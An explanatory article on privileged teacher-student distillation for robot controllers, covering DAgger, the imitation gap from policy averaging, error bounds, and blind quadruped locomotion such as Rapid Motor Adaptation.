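# What privileged teacher-student distillation in robotics teaches about shortcut inheritance

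## How does a robot learn from a teacher that can see the simulator's state?

Privileged teacher-student distillation trains a robot controller in two stages. First, a teacher controller learns a task in a simulator, using information that a real robot's sensors don't provide, such as the exact position of every object. Then a student controller learns to reproduce the teacher's actions from camera images and other sensor readings. Only the student runs on the real robot. Engineers have used this method for walking robots, drones, robot hands and self-driving cars.

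### States, observations and policies

A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what an agent observes into an action. A robot arm's policy might choose a small change to each joint angle about twenty times a second. The state of the world is everything that affects what happens next, including where the objects are, how fast they move and how much they weigh. An observation is the part of the state that reaches the agent. Partial observability means that the agent's observations do not determine the state. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a single camera image, which does not show how fast the robot is moving and may miss objects hidden behind others. Remembering earlier images helps with speed, which three frames in a row can show, but not with an object that has been out of view the whole time.

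*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of feedback a policy can learn from. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. In imitation learning, an expert demonstrates the task, and training reduces the difference between the agent's actions and the expert's.

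Reinforcement learning often takes millions of attempts, so engineers usually run it in simulation, where a fall breaks nothing and a thousand copies of the robot can practise at once. A simulator must track the complete state to compute the next moment, and it can also render what a camera would record. The two-stage recipe gives the complete state to the teacher and the rendered image to the student.

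### Why engineers split the training

A policy that learns from images by reinforcement learning must discover by trial and error which actions earn reward while also learning which patterns of pixels matter for choosing them. Mu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *When Should We Prefer State-to-Visual DAgger Over Visual Reinforcement Learning?*, suspect that the erratic signal from early exploration interferes with training the visual part of the network. Learning from images also requires extra computation, because the simulator must render an image at every step and the training program must update a large visual network.

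A teacher that reads the state avoids both difficulties. For one task, lifting a cube, Mu and colleagues gave the teacher a short list of numbers: the arm's joint readings and the cube's true position and orientation. A real arm also has the joint readings, but the cube's true position is privileged information, meaning information available to the teacher during training but not to the student in deployment.

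Across 16 simulated tasks, Mu and colleagues found that the two-stage method did much better than direct visual training on hard tasks, and equally well or slightly worse on easy ones. It took less wall-clock time in most cases, but on tasks both methods could solve, it did not clearly need fewer simulated steps. The researchers counted a task as hard if reinforcement learning from the state itself needed more than four million steps, a cutoff they acknowledge is rough.

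### Imitation and compounding errors

In the second stage, called imitation or distillation, engineers train a student to match a teacher's outputs. The simplest method is behaviour cloning. Engineers record the teacher at work and use supervised learning to train the student to predict the teacher's action in each recorded situation. Its weakness is that the recordings contain only situations the teacher encountered.

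Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) found this problem in the video game Super Mario Bros., as described in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Their teacher was a planning program that had full access to the game's internal state and could simulate the exact result of each button press. The student received a coarse description of the cells around Mario and chose its buttons five times a second. The planner always jumped well ahead of an obstacle. When a student trained to copy it failed to jump in time, it ended up right against the obstacle and often stayed stuck there, because the recordings contained no examples of what to do in that position. More recordings of the planner did not help, since they only added more early jumps.

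A student's errors can compound over the course of a task. Let ε be the probability that the student errs at any one step in situations the teacher visits, and let T be the number of steps in the task. An error at step t may take the student into unfamiliar situations for the remaining T − t steps, with a further error at each. Summed over all t, the expected number of errors can grow in proportion to T²ε, whereas independent predictions would give only Tε. A one-minute task at five decisions per second has 300 steps, so an error rate of one in a thousand could lead to as many as 90 expected errors.

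The remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It runs in rounds:

1. The student trains on recordings of the teacher.
2. The student acts, and the program records the situations it reaches.
3. The teacher labels each of those situations with the action it would have taken there.
4. The program adds the labelled situations to the dataset and retrains the student on all of it, then returns to step 2.

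In the Mario experiment, the early students kept getting stuck. The planner labelled those moments with the buttons that would free Mario, and later students learned to get free. After 20 rounds, the student covered about 3,000 units of distance per stage, out of a little over 4,200 for a complete stage.

The guarantee for DAgger replaces T²ε with uTε plus a constant. ε is the error on situations the student itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. If u is 5, the 300-step example gives 1.5 instead of 90, before the constant. If one mistake ruins every later step, u can be as large as T, and the advantage disappears.

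Later theory weakened this contrast. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proved in 2020 that, in the worst case, no algorithm avoids quadratic growth, even if it can query the teacher. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) then showed that behaviour cloning can achieve linear growth with a logarithmic training loss and a deterministic teacher that applies one fixed rule throughout. Their analysis mostly assumes that the student's network can represent the teacher's policy. That assumption fails whenever a privileged teacher's action depends on something missing from the student's observations, so these results do not settle which method suits the two-stage recipe.

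### Learning by Cheating

The recipe's nickname comes from *Learning by cheating* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2019), which trained a driving policy in CARLA, an urban driving simulator. The teacher received the car's speed, a navigation command (follow the lane, turn left, turn right or go straight) and a bird's-eye map of the car's surroundings in seven layers: road, lane boundaries, vehicles, pedestrians, and one each for green, yellow and red traffic lights. From these it predicted a series of points for the car to drive through, and a conventional controller converted the points into steering, throttle and braking.

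This teacher learned by cloning a hand-written autopilot from 100 recorded drives, about four hours in all, whereas most later teachers learned by reinforcement learning. The map was easy to shift and rotate slightly, so Chen and colleagues could place the teacher in positions that the autopilot never got into, such as facing the pavement, and teach it to steer back into its lane.

The student had the same speed reading and command as the teacher, but it had one image from a forward-facing camera instead of the map. It first cloned the teacher's outputs on the recorded drives. Then it drove for itself under DAgger, and the teacher labelled every situation the student reached. The teacher's network computed outputs for all four commands at once, so the student also learned from each frame what to do there under the other three commands.

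Chen and colleagues measured how much each ingredient mattered, on routes in a town and in weather that the student had not met in training:

| Training of the camera policy | Labels for all four commands | Labels on the student's own driving | Routes completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates the autopilot directly | no | no | 20% |
| Two stages | no | no | 16% |
| Two stages | no | yes | 64% |
| Two stages | yes | no | 96% |
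| Two stages | yes | yes | 100% |

In Chen and colleagues' results, the score rose because the teacher could supply an action for any situation and any command, which a fixed set of recordings cannot do. Separating learning to act from learning to see, their well-known explanation of the method, did not raise the score by itself. Rebuilding the teacher's map from the camera image and then acting on the rebuilt map was a poor substitute, completing at most 65% of routes in the unfamiliar town, because slightly unusual images produced wrong maps.

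The student's results were records in 2019. It completed every route of the original CARLA benchmark in the unfamiliar town and weather, though that benchmark counted a trip as a success even if the car hit something or ran a red light. On a stricter benchmark that failed a car for serious collisions, the student succeeded 85% of the time in dense traffic, compared with 67% for the best earlier system.

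Results were worse on a newer version of the simulator, which had different graphics and pedestrian behaviour. On empty streets in unfamiliar weather, the teacher still completed every route, but the student completed only 70%. Weather changes the camera image but not the map, so the student probably failed because it misread the image. In dense traffic, the teacher completed only 45% of routes and the student 39%, so most of the student's shortfall came from the teacher's own limitations.

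The method is still commonly used. Lee's graduate lecture notes, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), list it among the practical tips for robot learning. In *Revisiting Distribution Matching for State-to-Vision Policy Distillation in Laparoscopic Robotic Manipulation* (2026), the teacher receives the coordinates of needles and gauze in simulated surgery, while the student receives camera frames and the position of its own gripper. In *E2DRL* (2026), a project on obstacle avoidance for four-legged robots, the teacher controls the robot at the start of the second stage, and its share of control then falls steadily to zero.

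The original reason for training in two stages has weakened, though. In *One Phase Is Enough*, Marangola, Bronars and colleagues (2026) trained a camera policy directly by reinforcement learning, on top of an unchanged, ready-made vision network. Only an auxiliary network, which scored the policy's progress during training, received the simulator's state. With equal computing budgets, the directly trained policy averaged 81% success across three tasks on a real robot arm, compared with 51% for the two-stage student. In simulation, their success rates were within six percentage points of each other on every task.

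### When a teacher's rule becomes a shortcut

A shortcut is a decision rule that scores well in training by relying on a cue that will be missing or misleading in deployment. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, so testing on such pictures could not have revealed that it was classifying by location instead of shape. When the shapes moved, it fell to random guessing.

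By this definition, a rule is a shortcut only relative to the conditions in which a policy will have to work. A driving teacher that brakes because its map shows a pedestrian behind a parked van is using simulator state legitimately, since it will never have to drive without the map. The difficulty arises for the student, which has to work without that state.

A teacher can also have shortcuts in the ordinary sense, and those may pass to the student unchanged. For example, a teacher might learn to stop whenever the car ahead stops, while ignoring the traffic light. The car ahead appears both on the teacher's map and in the student's camera image, so the student can copy the rule exactly, and both will run a red light when there is no car in front. DAgger does not correct this, because the same faulty teacher provides the labels.

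The student cannot copy the teacher's rule of braking for the pedestrian hidden behind the van. The scene can look identical to the camera with or without the pedestrian, and the student then has to respond the same way in both cases, often with some average of the teacher's actions.

The student may instead replace the teacher's cue with another that it can see. If pedestrians in the training town mostly step out from behind vans, braking for vans will match the teacher's labels fairly well, but it will fail in a town where vans are just parked. Students can pick up such substitutes even from a teacher whose reasons are sound and fully visible to them. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) describe a cloned driver whose camera view includes the dashboard. An indicator lights up whenever the brake is on, so the student learns to brake when the light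 is on, and on the road it fails to brake when it should. That case is an illustration, but they also tested the idea on Atari games by printing the player's previous action on the screen. In Pong, the student that could see the previous action predicted the teacher's moves on unseen recordings better than a student that couldn't, but scored worse when it played.

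## What does the student learn when the teacher acts on hidden information?

Imitation trains the student to reproduce the teacher's average behaviour over all the states that look the same to the student. In the parked-van example, suppose that one scene in ten has a pedestrian behind the van. The teacher brakes in that scene and drives on in the other nine. All ten look identical to the student, so it matches the teacher best by braking with a probability of one in ten in every scene, including the one with the pedestrian. A careful driver with the same view would slow down every time.

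### The policy-averaging result

*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term "imitation gap" for the difference between the teacher's policy and the best imitation possible from the student's observations. The paper also derives that best imitation.

Let s be the full state and f the function that turns it into the student's observation, so that o = f(s). The teacher's policy assigns a probability π_T(a | s) to each action a. The student's policy assigns π_S(a | o), which may depend on o alone. Training looks for the student policy that minimises the cross-entropy

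−Σₐ π_T(a | s) log π_S(a | o),

averaged over the states in the training data. This loss is large when the student gives a low probability to something the teacher does. If the student can represent every policy that depends only on o, the minimum is at

π_S(a | o) = E[ π_T(a | s) | f(s) = o ].

The right-hand side is the teacher's probability of taking action a, averaged over all the states that produce observation o. Each state counts in proportion to how often it occurs in the training data. Weihs and colleagues call this policy averaging, and the proof is short:

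1. Group the training states by the observation they produce. The student has to give the same answer throughout a group.
2. The loss is linear in the teacher's probabilities. The average loss within a group is therefore −Σₐ p(a) log π_S(a | o), where p(a) is the teacher's average probability of action a in that group.
3. By Gibbs' inequality, a standard result in information theory, −Σₐ p(a) log q(a) is smallest when q = p. The student can choose its answer for each observation separately, so it minimises the total loss by answering p in every group.

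The loss does not fall to zero at this minimum. If the teacher always takes the same action in a given state, the remaining loss is the entropy of the teacher's action given the student's observation, which measures how unpredictable that action is to the student. When the teacher goes left in half of the states and right in the other half, the entropy is log 2, or about 0.69 per step, and further training cannot lower it.

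### Poisoned Doors and the lighthouse

Weihs and colleagues illustrate the result with a game called Poisoned Doors. In the version with four doors, the first door has a code lock and a reward of 1 behind it. The other three are unlocked. In each episode, one of these three, chosen at random, has a reward of 2 behind it, and the other two have −2. The teacher's input includes the location of the 2, so it opens that door at once and earns 2 every time.

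The student can't tell which of the three free doors hides the 2. The teacher opens each of them in a third of the episodes, so the student's best imitation is to pick one of the three at random, which earns (2 − 2 − 2)/3, or about −0.67, on average. A player who doesn't know where the 2 is should open the first door and take the 1, since the code never changes and the player can learn it by trial and error. But the teacher never opens the first door, so the student learns to avoid it too. The student does worse with more free doors, earning an average of −2(n − 3)/(n − 1) with n doors in total, which approaches −2 as n grows.

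The second example is a corridor with cells numbered from −N to N. The agent starts at 0, and the goal is at one end or the other with equal probability. The teacher knows which end and walks straight there. The student sees only the cells within a distance i, but it remembers everything it has seen and done. Its best policy is to walk to one end and turn round if the goal isn't there. The best imitation of the teacher does much worse, because the student moves at random until one end comes into view. Up to that point, half of the teacher's labels for any given situation are "left" and half are "right".

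For N = 10 and i = 1, the teacher takes 10 steps. The best policy without the hidden fact takes 19 on average, because it spends 9 steps bringing one end into view and then either 1 or 19 more reaching the goal. The imitator's random walk takes 9² = 81 steps on average to bring an end into view, so its average total is 91.

Weihs and colleagues tested a two-dimensional version, with the goal in a random corner of a square grid. They varied how far the teacher and the student could see, and trained 25 students for each combination. Students generally came close to the best possible policy when the teacher saw exactly as far as they did, but did much worse when it saw even slightly further. The widest differences in sight did not always produce the worst students, though. The imitation gap was also not the only source of failure, because some students failed even when the teacher saw exactly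 as far as they did. Depending on the range of sight, between 52% and 100% of the students that cloned such a teacher came within 5% of the optimum in the training time allowed.

### Averaging a steering angle

In both games, the student chooses at random among actions the teacher takes. But when the action is continuous, such as a steering angle, the student can learn an action the teacher never takes.

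Suppose a broken-down lorry blocks the road ahead, and only the teacher's map shows which side is clear beyond it. The teacher steers 20 degrees left in half of these states and 20 degrees right in the other half, but the student's image is the same in all of them. If engineers train the student to minimize squared error with a single angle c, its expected loss is the variance of the teacher's angles plus the squared distance between c and their mean. The loss is lowest at c = 0, which takes the car straight into the lorry. Driving straight ahead gives a loss of 400 squared degrees, while steering 20 degrees to either side gives 800.

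A student that outputs a probability distribution with two peaks can avoid the lorry, because it can give half of its probability to each side instead of averaging them. It still picks the blocked side half of the time, so the imitation gap remains, and it may change sides halfway if it draws a new action at every step.

### Why the average costs reward

The imitation loss doesn't account for how much each mistake reduces the reward. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (Li, Xie and Lu, 2025) shows this with a game in which two doors are equally likely to be correct. The left door gives a reward of 2 when it is correct, the right door gives 1 when it is correct, and a wrong choice gives nothing. A teacher that knows the correct door earns 1.5 on average. A student that imitates it opens a door at random and averages 0.75, while always opening the left door would average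 1.

To find that better policy, the student would have to average each action's reward over the possible states and then pick the action with the highest average. In imitation, the teacher first picks the best action in each state, and the student then averages those picks.

Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information*, proved that this problem does not depend on the details of training. Let κ measure how well observations distinguish between states, where a κ of 1 means that each observation reveals the state. For any κ and any r between 0 and 1, they constructed a problem in which the distilled policy earns at least (1 − r)(1 − κ)/4 less reward than the best available policy. This holds even with unlimited data, regardless of which policy collected the training situations. It also holds for the common f-divergences,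 a broad family of measures of the difference between two policies, so the problem is not specific to cross-entropy.

Their problem has one step and two states, A and B. Guessing the state correctly earns a reward of 1 in A and r in B, and a wrong guess earns nothing. State A always produces the reading x. State B produces x with probability 1 − κ, and otherwise produces y, which reveals the state. A is just rare enough that both states are equally likely after an x. The imitator then guesses at random, although guessing A has a higher expected reward. With κ = 0.5 and r = 0.1, the imitator earns 0.217 on average and the best policy earns 0.367.

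This tiny, artificial example shows that imitation can fail this way, but not how often real robots face such a choice. It belongs to a class of problems for which other algorithms can provably find near-optimal policies in quasi-polynomial time, which grows only somewhat faster than polynomial time. Imitation therefore failed because matching the teacher was the wrong objective, not because the student's task was unreasonably hard.

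### When the gap is zero

Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, a paper on training teachers that students can imitate, give a sufficient condition for a zero gap. The teacher's action must be independent of the teacher's own observation once the student's observation is known:

a_T ⊥ o_T | o_S.

A teacher is realizable if someone who knows what the student sees can predict the teacher's action just as well without knowing what the teacher sees. The student can then compute the teacher's actions from its own observations.

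A teacher can see more than the student and still be realizable, because the condition concerns only how the teacher acts. For example, a walking teacher that reads the exact friction of the floor can still be realizable if it walks the same way on every floor, or if the student's camera shows which floor it is on. But a single hidden fact is enough to break the condition. If two states that look the same to the student both occur in training, and the teacher acts differently in them, the lowest possible imitation loss is above zero.

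A student whose policy differs from the teacher's doesn't always earn less reward. If a hidden fact only determines which of two equally good doors the teacher picks, a student that chooses between them at random loses no reward. But imitating such a teacher can do harm when actions are continuous. Suppose a lorry blocks the road ahead, both sides are clear, and an irrelevant hidden detail determines which side the teacher picks. A student that minimises squared error will average the two directions and drive straight into the lorry.

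### How much reward an imitation error can cost

If the student's imitation error is small enough, there is a limit on how much reward it can lose. Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, proved the bound that Mammadov and colleagues use:

V_T − V_S ≤ 2√2 · R_max · √ε / (1 − γ)².

V_T and V_S are the expected total rewards of the teacher and the student, and R_max is the largest reward or penalty possible in one step. The discount factor γ gives a reward t steps ahead the weight γᵗ, so the effective horizon is about 1/(1 − γ) steps. The imitation error ε is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies, averaged over the states the teacher visits. It equals the cross-entropy minus the part due to the teacher's own randomness, and it is zero when the policies agree.

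With a typical discount factor of 0.99, which Weihs and colleagues also used, the bound is about 28,284 · R_max · √ε. The total reward of any policy lies between −100 R_max and 100 R_max, so two policies can differ by at most 200 R_max. The bound is therefore informative only when ε is below 0.00005. At an ε of 0.01, which would look like a good fit in training, the bound is 2,828 R_max, or 14 times the largest possible difference. A state in which the student can only choose at random between two actions contributes 0.69 to the average, so one such state in every 14,000 steps is enough to make the bound uninformative.

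Much of this looseness comes from how the formula measures error. *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (2019) gives a version without the square root, which is 2R_max/(1 − γ)² times the average total variation distance between the policies. If the teacher always takes the same action in a given state, this distance is the share of steps on which the student takes a different action.

An example from Xu and colleagues shows how much the two versions of the bound can differ. The agent makes one choice at the start, which sets the reward to either 1 or −1 for every later step. The teacher chooses the good branch with probability 0.9, and its clone with probability 0.85. At a discount factor of 0.99, the clone earns 9.9 less than the teacher. The total-variation bound gives 10, which is almost exact, while the bound with the square root gives about 295. The gap does depend on the squared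 horizon here, and Xu and colleagues conclude that this dependence is unavoidable in the worst case.

Both formulas set upper limits on the loss, so a large value does not prove that the student will do badly. When the student lacks information the teacher acts on, ε cannot reach zero, so longer training cannot bring these limits down to zero.

### Why more data, a larger network or DAgger does not close the gap

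The Mario player's errors compounded because the student reached situations missing from its training data. Policy averaging, by contrast, occurs even in situations the student has seen many times. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026), which trains a robot to retrieve objects from clutter, treats DAgger as a remedy for unfamiliar situations, and treats different states that look alike as a separate problem of realizability.

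More data gives the student a more accurate estimate of the teacher's average, but that average is already wrong. A larger network doesn't help either, because the proof assumes that the student can represent any policy based on its observations. DAgger changes how often each state appears in the training data, which changes the weights in the average, but the teacher still gives conflicting labels for the same observation.

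In Poisoned Doors, even the weights stay the same, because every episode starts with the same view. Weihs and colleagues ran the four-door game with a code of ten digits, each 0, 1 or 2. Behaviour cloning scored −0.60 and DAgger scored −0.59. Both are slightly above the theoretical −0.67, probably because each score is an estimate of the best result from ten training runs. Reinforcement learning without a teacher scored 0, which suggests it learned to avoid the poisoned doors but didn't find the right code among 59,049 possibilities. Their own method, ADVISOR, scored 1. It relies on reward wherever the student can't reproduce the teacher's choice.

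Evidence on network size comes from outside robotics. In *Active Feature Acquisition by Distilling an Oracle Teacher*, Meng, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained students to choose which measurement to take next, such as which medical test to order. The teacher knew the correct diagnosis and the results of tests not yet ordered, while the student knew only the results so far. To estimate the highest agreement with the teacher that a student of any size could reach, the researchers grouped cases with similar results so far and counted how often the teacher made its most common choice within each group. The estimated ceiling was between 30% and 53%, depending on the dataset.

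Changing the student's network moved its average accuracy by at most about one percentage point. Even a student trained on the test cases closed only 16% to 54% of the remaining gap with the teacher. The estimated ceiling relies on assuming that cases with similar results call for similar choices, but these further tests support the view that missing information was the main limit.

The students trained by Meng and colleagues nevertheless performed well. On a set of brain tumour cases, they achieved 90% of the possible gain in accuracy for less than a quarter of the cost of ordering every test. A student can therefore perform well even when it rarely agrees with its privileged teacher. Disagreement does more damage in a game like Poisoned Doors, where most alternatives to the teacher's choice are harmful.

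### What memory changes

If the student has memory, o in the averaging formula stands for its whole history of observations and actions. The formula still holds, but the average covers fewer states, because two states that look the same now may have looked different earlier. For example, a student that saw the pedestrian walk behind the van can brake based on that earlier observation.

Memory doesn't help when the history contains nothing about the hidden fact. In Poisoned Doors, the student has to choose a door before it has observed anything useful. In the lighthouse corridor, the student remembers every cell and move but still wanders, because only the ends of the corridor carry any information and the teacher's labels never train it to go there and look. Li and colleagues give a simpler case with two doors, where opening the correct one gives a reward of 1 and listening first subtracts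 0.1. Listening and then opening the correct door therefore gives 0.9. The teacher is given the answer and never listens, so the student doesn't learn to listen and guesses at random, for an average reward of 0.5.

A remembered history can also mislead the student, because it includes the student's own actions. In recordings of the lighthouse teacher, three steps to the right always mean that the goal is on the right. By the averaging formula, a student that clones these recordings will pick its first step at random and then always continue in the same direction, because it treats that step as evidence of where the goal is. It reaches one end of the corridor faster than a random walk would, but if the goal isn't there, it faces a situation that isn't in any recording. The Pong player that could see its previous action had a similar problem. DAgger helps with this mistake because the student's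 own random steps carry no information about the goal. As these steps fill the training data, the average returns towards half left and half right, and the student goes back to wandering.

Cai and colleagues identified a condition under which distillation works, which they call the deterministic filter condition. The first observation must reveal the first state. After that, the previous state, the last action and the new observation must together determine the new state. A student can then keep track of the state throughout the task, even if no later observation would reveal it alone. They proved that, under this condition, a form of distillation finds a near-optimal policy using data and computation that grow polynomially with the size of the problem. Real robots rarely meet the condition exactly, but a walking robot can often infer much of what it needs to know about the ground from its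 own recent movements.

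## Why can walking robots often do without the hidden information, and when can they not?

Walking robots are among the clearest successes of privileged distillation. The simulator gives the teacher the floor's friction, the robot's load and the exact position of the ground, while many students don't even have a camera. These students still walk well because friction and load change how the robot's joints move, so a second or less of joint readings can reveal much of what the teacher was given. Students do worse when they need information before the robot's foot touches the ground, such as where the next stepping stone begins.

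### Robots that walk blind

*Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues, 2020) describes a controller trained for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. The teacher was given the true shape of the terrain and where the robot was touching it. The student was given only measurements from the robot's joint sensors and an inertial measurement unit, which senses rotation and acceleration. Its input included a history of these measurements, not just the latest ones. The researchers also tried training the student directly by reinforcement learning, without the teacher, but it did not learn to walk in a reasonable time.

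The simulator contained only rigid ground, such as hills and steps, but the real robot walked through mud, snow, rubble, thick vegetation and running water. In a forest, the student never failed, while an established controller often failed on loose branches, vegetation and mud. The student also controlled two robots without failure in four 60-minute missions at the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a contest for robots exploring underground spaces.

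The blind robot learned a reflex for climbing steps that nobody had programmed. In normal walking on flat ground, its front feet rise less than 14 cm, so they hit a step of 16.8 cm. The robot then lifted the trapped foot as high as 22.5 cm and climbed over. It also reacted when its shin hit the step instead of its foot. However, it could respond only after hitting the step.

A year later, in *RMA* (Rapid Motor Adaptation), Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) trained a blind controller for a cheaper four-legged robot weighing about 12 kg. The robot walked on sand, mud, hiking trails, tall grass and a dirt pile without failing in any trial. It succeeded in 80% of trials across piles of cement and pebbles, and in 70% down the stairs of a hiking trail. Training had included no stairs, and the robot could not detect the edge of a step before reaching it. Either could explain the lower success rate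 on stairs. *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots* (2022) applied the same method to a two-legged robot, using about two seconds of past readings instead of half a second.

In *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2022), Miki, Lee and colleagues then added measurements of the terrain ahead. Their controller had a memory and combined what the robot felt with what it saw, which made it robust outdoors, according to *PROOF* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026).

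### How joint readings reveal the hidden facts

A walking policy usually outputs a target angle for each joint, and a simple motor controller pulls the joint towards that target like a spring. The joint rarely reaches the target exactly. The difference between the commanded and actual movement depends on friction, load and the other hidden facts, and Kumar and colleagues built their method on this dependence.

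A student that remembers its commands and the resulting joint angles can detect a heavier load, because the load makes a joint settle further from its target. If a joint is holding still against a torque τ and its motor controller has stiffness K, it settles short of the target by τ/K. With a stiffness of 55 newton metres per radian, an extra torque of 5.5 newton metres makes the joint settle another 0.1 radians short, or nearly 6 degrees.

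The student can't always tell which hidden fact has changed. A torque of 5 newton metres on a softer joint, with a stiffness of 50, also produces a lag of 0.1 radians. But the right response in both cases is to set the target 0.1 radians further on. The student doesn't need to tell two states apart if the teacher would act the same way in both.

Rapid Motor Adaptation makes use of this in three steps:

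1. Reinforcement learning trains a base policy in simulation. An encoder network compresses 17 hidden numbers, including friction and payload, into a list of eight, called z. The base policy receives z together with the robot's current state and its previous action.
2. Supervised learning trains a second network, the adaptation module, to estimate z from the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second. It minimises the squared error ‖ẑ − z‖², where ẑ is the estimate.
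3. On the real robot, the base policy runs unchanged, with ẑ in place of z. The adaptation module updates its estimate ten times a second, and the base policy chooses an action a hundred times a second.

The student thus keeps the teacher's rule for choosing actions and learns only to estimate the rule's missing input. When Kumar and colleagues compared this with a single policy that took the whole history as input, the single policy walked unnaturally and performed poorly even in simulation. Estimating the missing input separately also makes sense because friction and load usually stay the same over many steps, while the joint angles change constantly.

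Estimating z still involves averaging. If half a second of readings fits both a slippery floor and a rough one, the squared error is lowest when ẑ lies between the two values of z. Averaging left and right was disastrous for the driver facing a blocked road, but a gait suited to medium friction is usually a tolerable compromise, and the next few footfalls produce readings that improve the estimate.

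The module also needs examples of bad walking, just as the Mario player needed examples of being stuck. Kumar and colleagues therefore used DAgger's approach, but with the true z as the label instead of an action. They let the robot walk with the module's own estimates, which were random at first, and trained the module on the resulting stumbles.

### How sure can the student be of the state?

Song and colleagues developed a theory of when this kind of inference is good enough for distillation. It starts from the student's belief, the probability that each possible state is the true one, given everything the student has observed and done. Let b_h(s) be the probability of state s at step h. The decodability error of a policy π at that step is

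ε_h(π) = E[ 1 − maxₛ b_h(s) ],

where E is the average over the histories that π produces. In plain words, it is the chance that the student's best guess about the state is wrong.

The error limits how much reward distillation can lose. Scale the rewards so that the total for a task lies between 0 and 1, and consider an ideal imitator, which remembers everything and averages the teacher's actions according to its belief. Its total reward V_S then satisfies

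V_T − V_S ≤ 2 Σ_h ε_h,

where V_T is the teacher's total reward and the sum runs over all steps. A student that can nearly always work out the state will therefore do nearly as well as its teacher.

Whether the sum stays small depends on how the hidden facts change. Suppose a floor is either icy or dry with equal probability, and each step gives the robot one reading that is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. After one reading, the robot's best guess is wrong 10% of the time. That falls to 2.8% after three readings and 0.9% after five. But if the floor changed at random between steps, the old readings would be worthless and the error would stay at 10%.

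Song and colleagues proved general versions of both cases. In their model, each observation identifies the state except with probability δ, when it can be arbitrarily misleading. If the dynamics are deterministic, meaning that the state and action fully determine the next state, then

ε_h ≤ min{ δ, (Cδ)^((h−1)/6) },

where C is a constant. When δ is small enough, this limit shrinks geometrically from step to step, because new observations narrow the belief and nothing spreads it out again. The sum over all steps is then at most proportional to δ, even for a very long task. A student that remembers only its last L observations and actions may lose up to 2H√S(8δ)^(L/2) more, where H is the number of steps and S the number of states. For δ = 0.01, each extra remembered step multiplies this term by about 0.28.

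With random dynamics, memory may not help at all. Song and colleagues constructed a problem in which the state is reshuffled at every step and the teacher has a different action for each state. A student with any length of memory misidentifies the state with probability δ (at most a half) at each step. If δ is 0.01 and the task has 300 steps, the student has about a 5% chance of choosing the teacher's action at every step. The difference between the teacher's behaviour and the best imitation grows in proportion to δH, where H is the number of steps, until it levels off.

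This result limits how closely the student can match the teacher, but not how much reward it can earn. The reshuffling problem is easy for reinforcement learning because nothing carries over from one step to the next, so the algorithm only has to learn which action earns the most reward on average after each observation. More generally, Song and colleagues proved that a reinforcement learning algorithm can reduce its shortfall by using a longer memory, even under random dynamics, as long as δ is small. However, the computing time grows exponentially with the length of the memory.

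### Motor noise and the limits of imitation

Song and colleagues tested these predictions on three simulated bodies controlled from camera images: a two-legged walker, a dog and a humanoid. The teachers read the full state, while the students saw the three most recent images. The researchers compared students trained by behaviour cloning and DAgger with policies trained directly by reinforcement learning on the same images. The images did not seem to determine the state completely. A network trained to predict the state from them kept making errors, especially early in each run, though imperfect training could also explain some of the errors.

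Without added noise, DAgger matched or beat reinforcement learning on all three bodies and took less time to train. Behaviour cloning was competitive on the walker but fell short on the dog and the humanoid. Its shortfall also grew as Song and colleagues lengthened the task from 50 to 450 steps. Foster, Block and Misra had found little such growth in similar tasks when the student could represent the teacher's policy. The comparison suggests that behaviour cloning's errors compound mainly because the teacher acts on information the student lacks, and less because the student has too few recordings.

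The researchers then made the dynamics random by adding noise to every motor command of the humanoid and the dog. As the noise increased, reinforcement learning generally outperformed DAgger by a wider margin. More past images did not help the DAgger student, but they sometimes improved reinforcement learning, which then took longer to train. Both results fit the theory.

The theory's explanation has weaker support than its prediction. Song and colleagues also measured how much a learned estimate of the state changed when they shortened its memory. By this measure, the dog was the hardest of the three bodies to track from a few images, yet reinforcement learning came closest to the optimum on the dog. Adding motor noise barely changed the measure. The noise was also artificial, and a real robot's motors and surroundings may be unpredictable in other ways.

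### A better teacher for a noisy robot

Song and colleagues found that a robot with noisy motors can learn better from a teacher trained with more noise than the robot itself faces. They trained five teachers for each body, with noise levels from 0.1 to 0.5, and distilled each into a student that had to cope with a level of 0.2. Some of the teachers trained above 0.2 produced better students than the one trained at 0.2. The gain was substantial for the humanoid and modest for the dog.

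Their explanation is that the student needs to predict the teacher's action, and can sometimes do so without knowing the state. They therefore replaced decodability error with an action-prediction error,

E[ 1 − maxₐ Σₛ b_h(s) π_T(a | s) ],

which is the chance that the student's best guess about the teacher's action is wrong. The same kind of limit on lost reward holds with this quantity. It is small if the teacher acts alike in states that the student is likely to confuse, as with the two joints that both lagged by 0.1 radians.

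A humanoid may be leaning forward by two degrees or three, a difference too small for its camera to detect. A teacher with perfectly reliable motors may have learned a different, finely tuned correction for each angle. A teacher with noisy motors can't execute such fine corrections, so it may learn one cautious response that works for both, and the student can copy that. In the experiments, the noisier teachers that produced better students did take more predictable actions. The advantage of a noisy teacher disappeared when the student's own motors had no noise, probably because the student could then work out the state well enough anyway.

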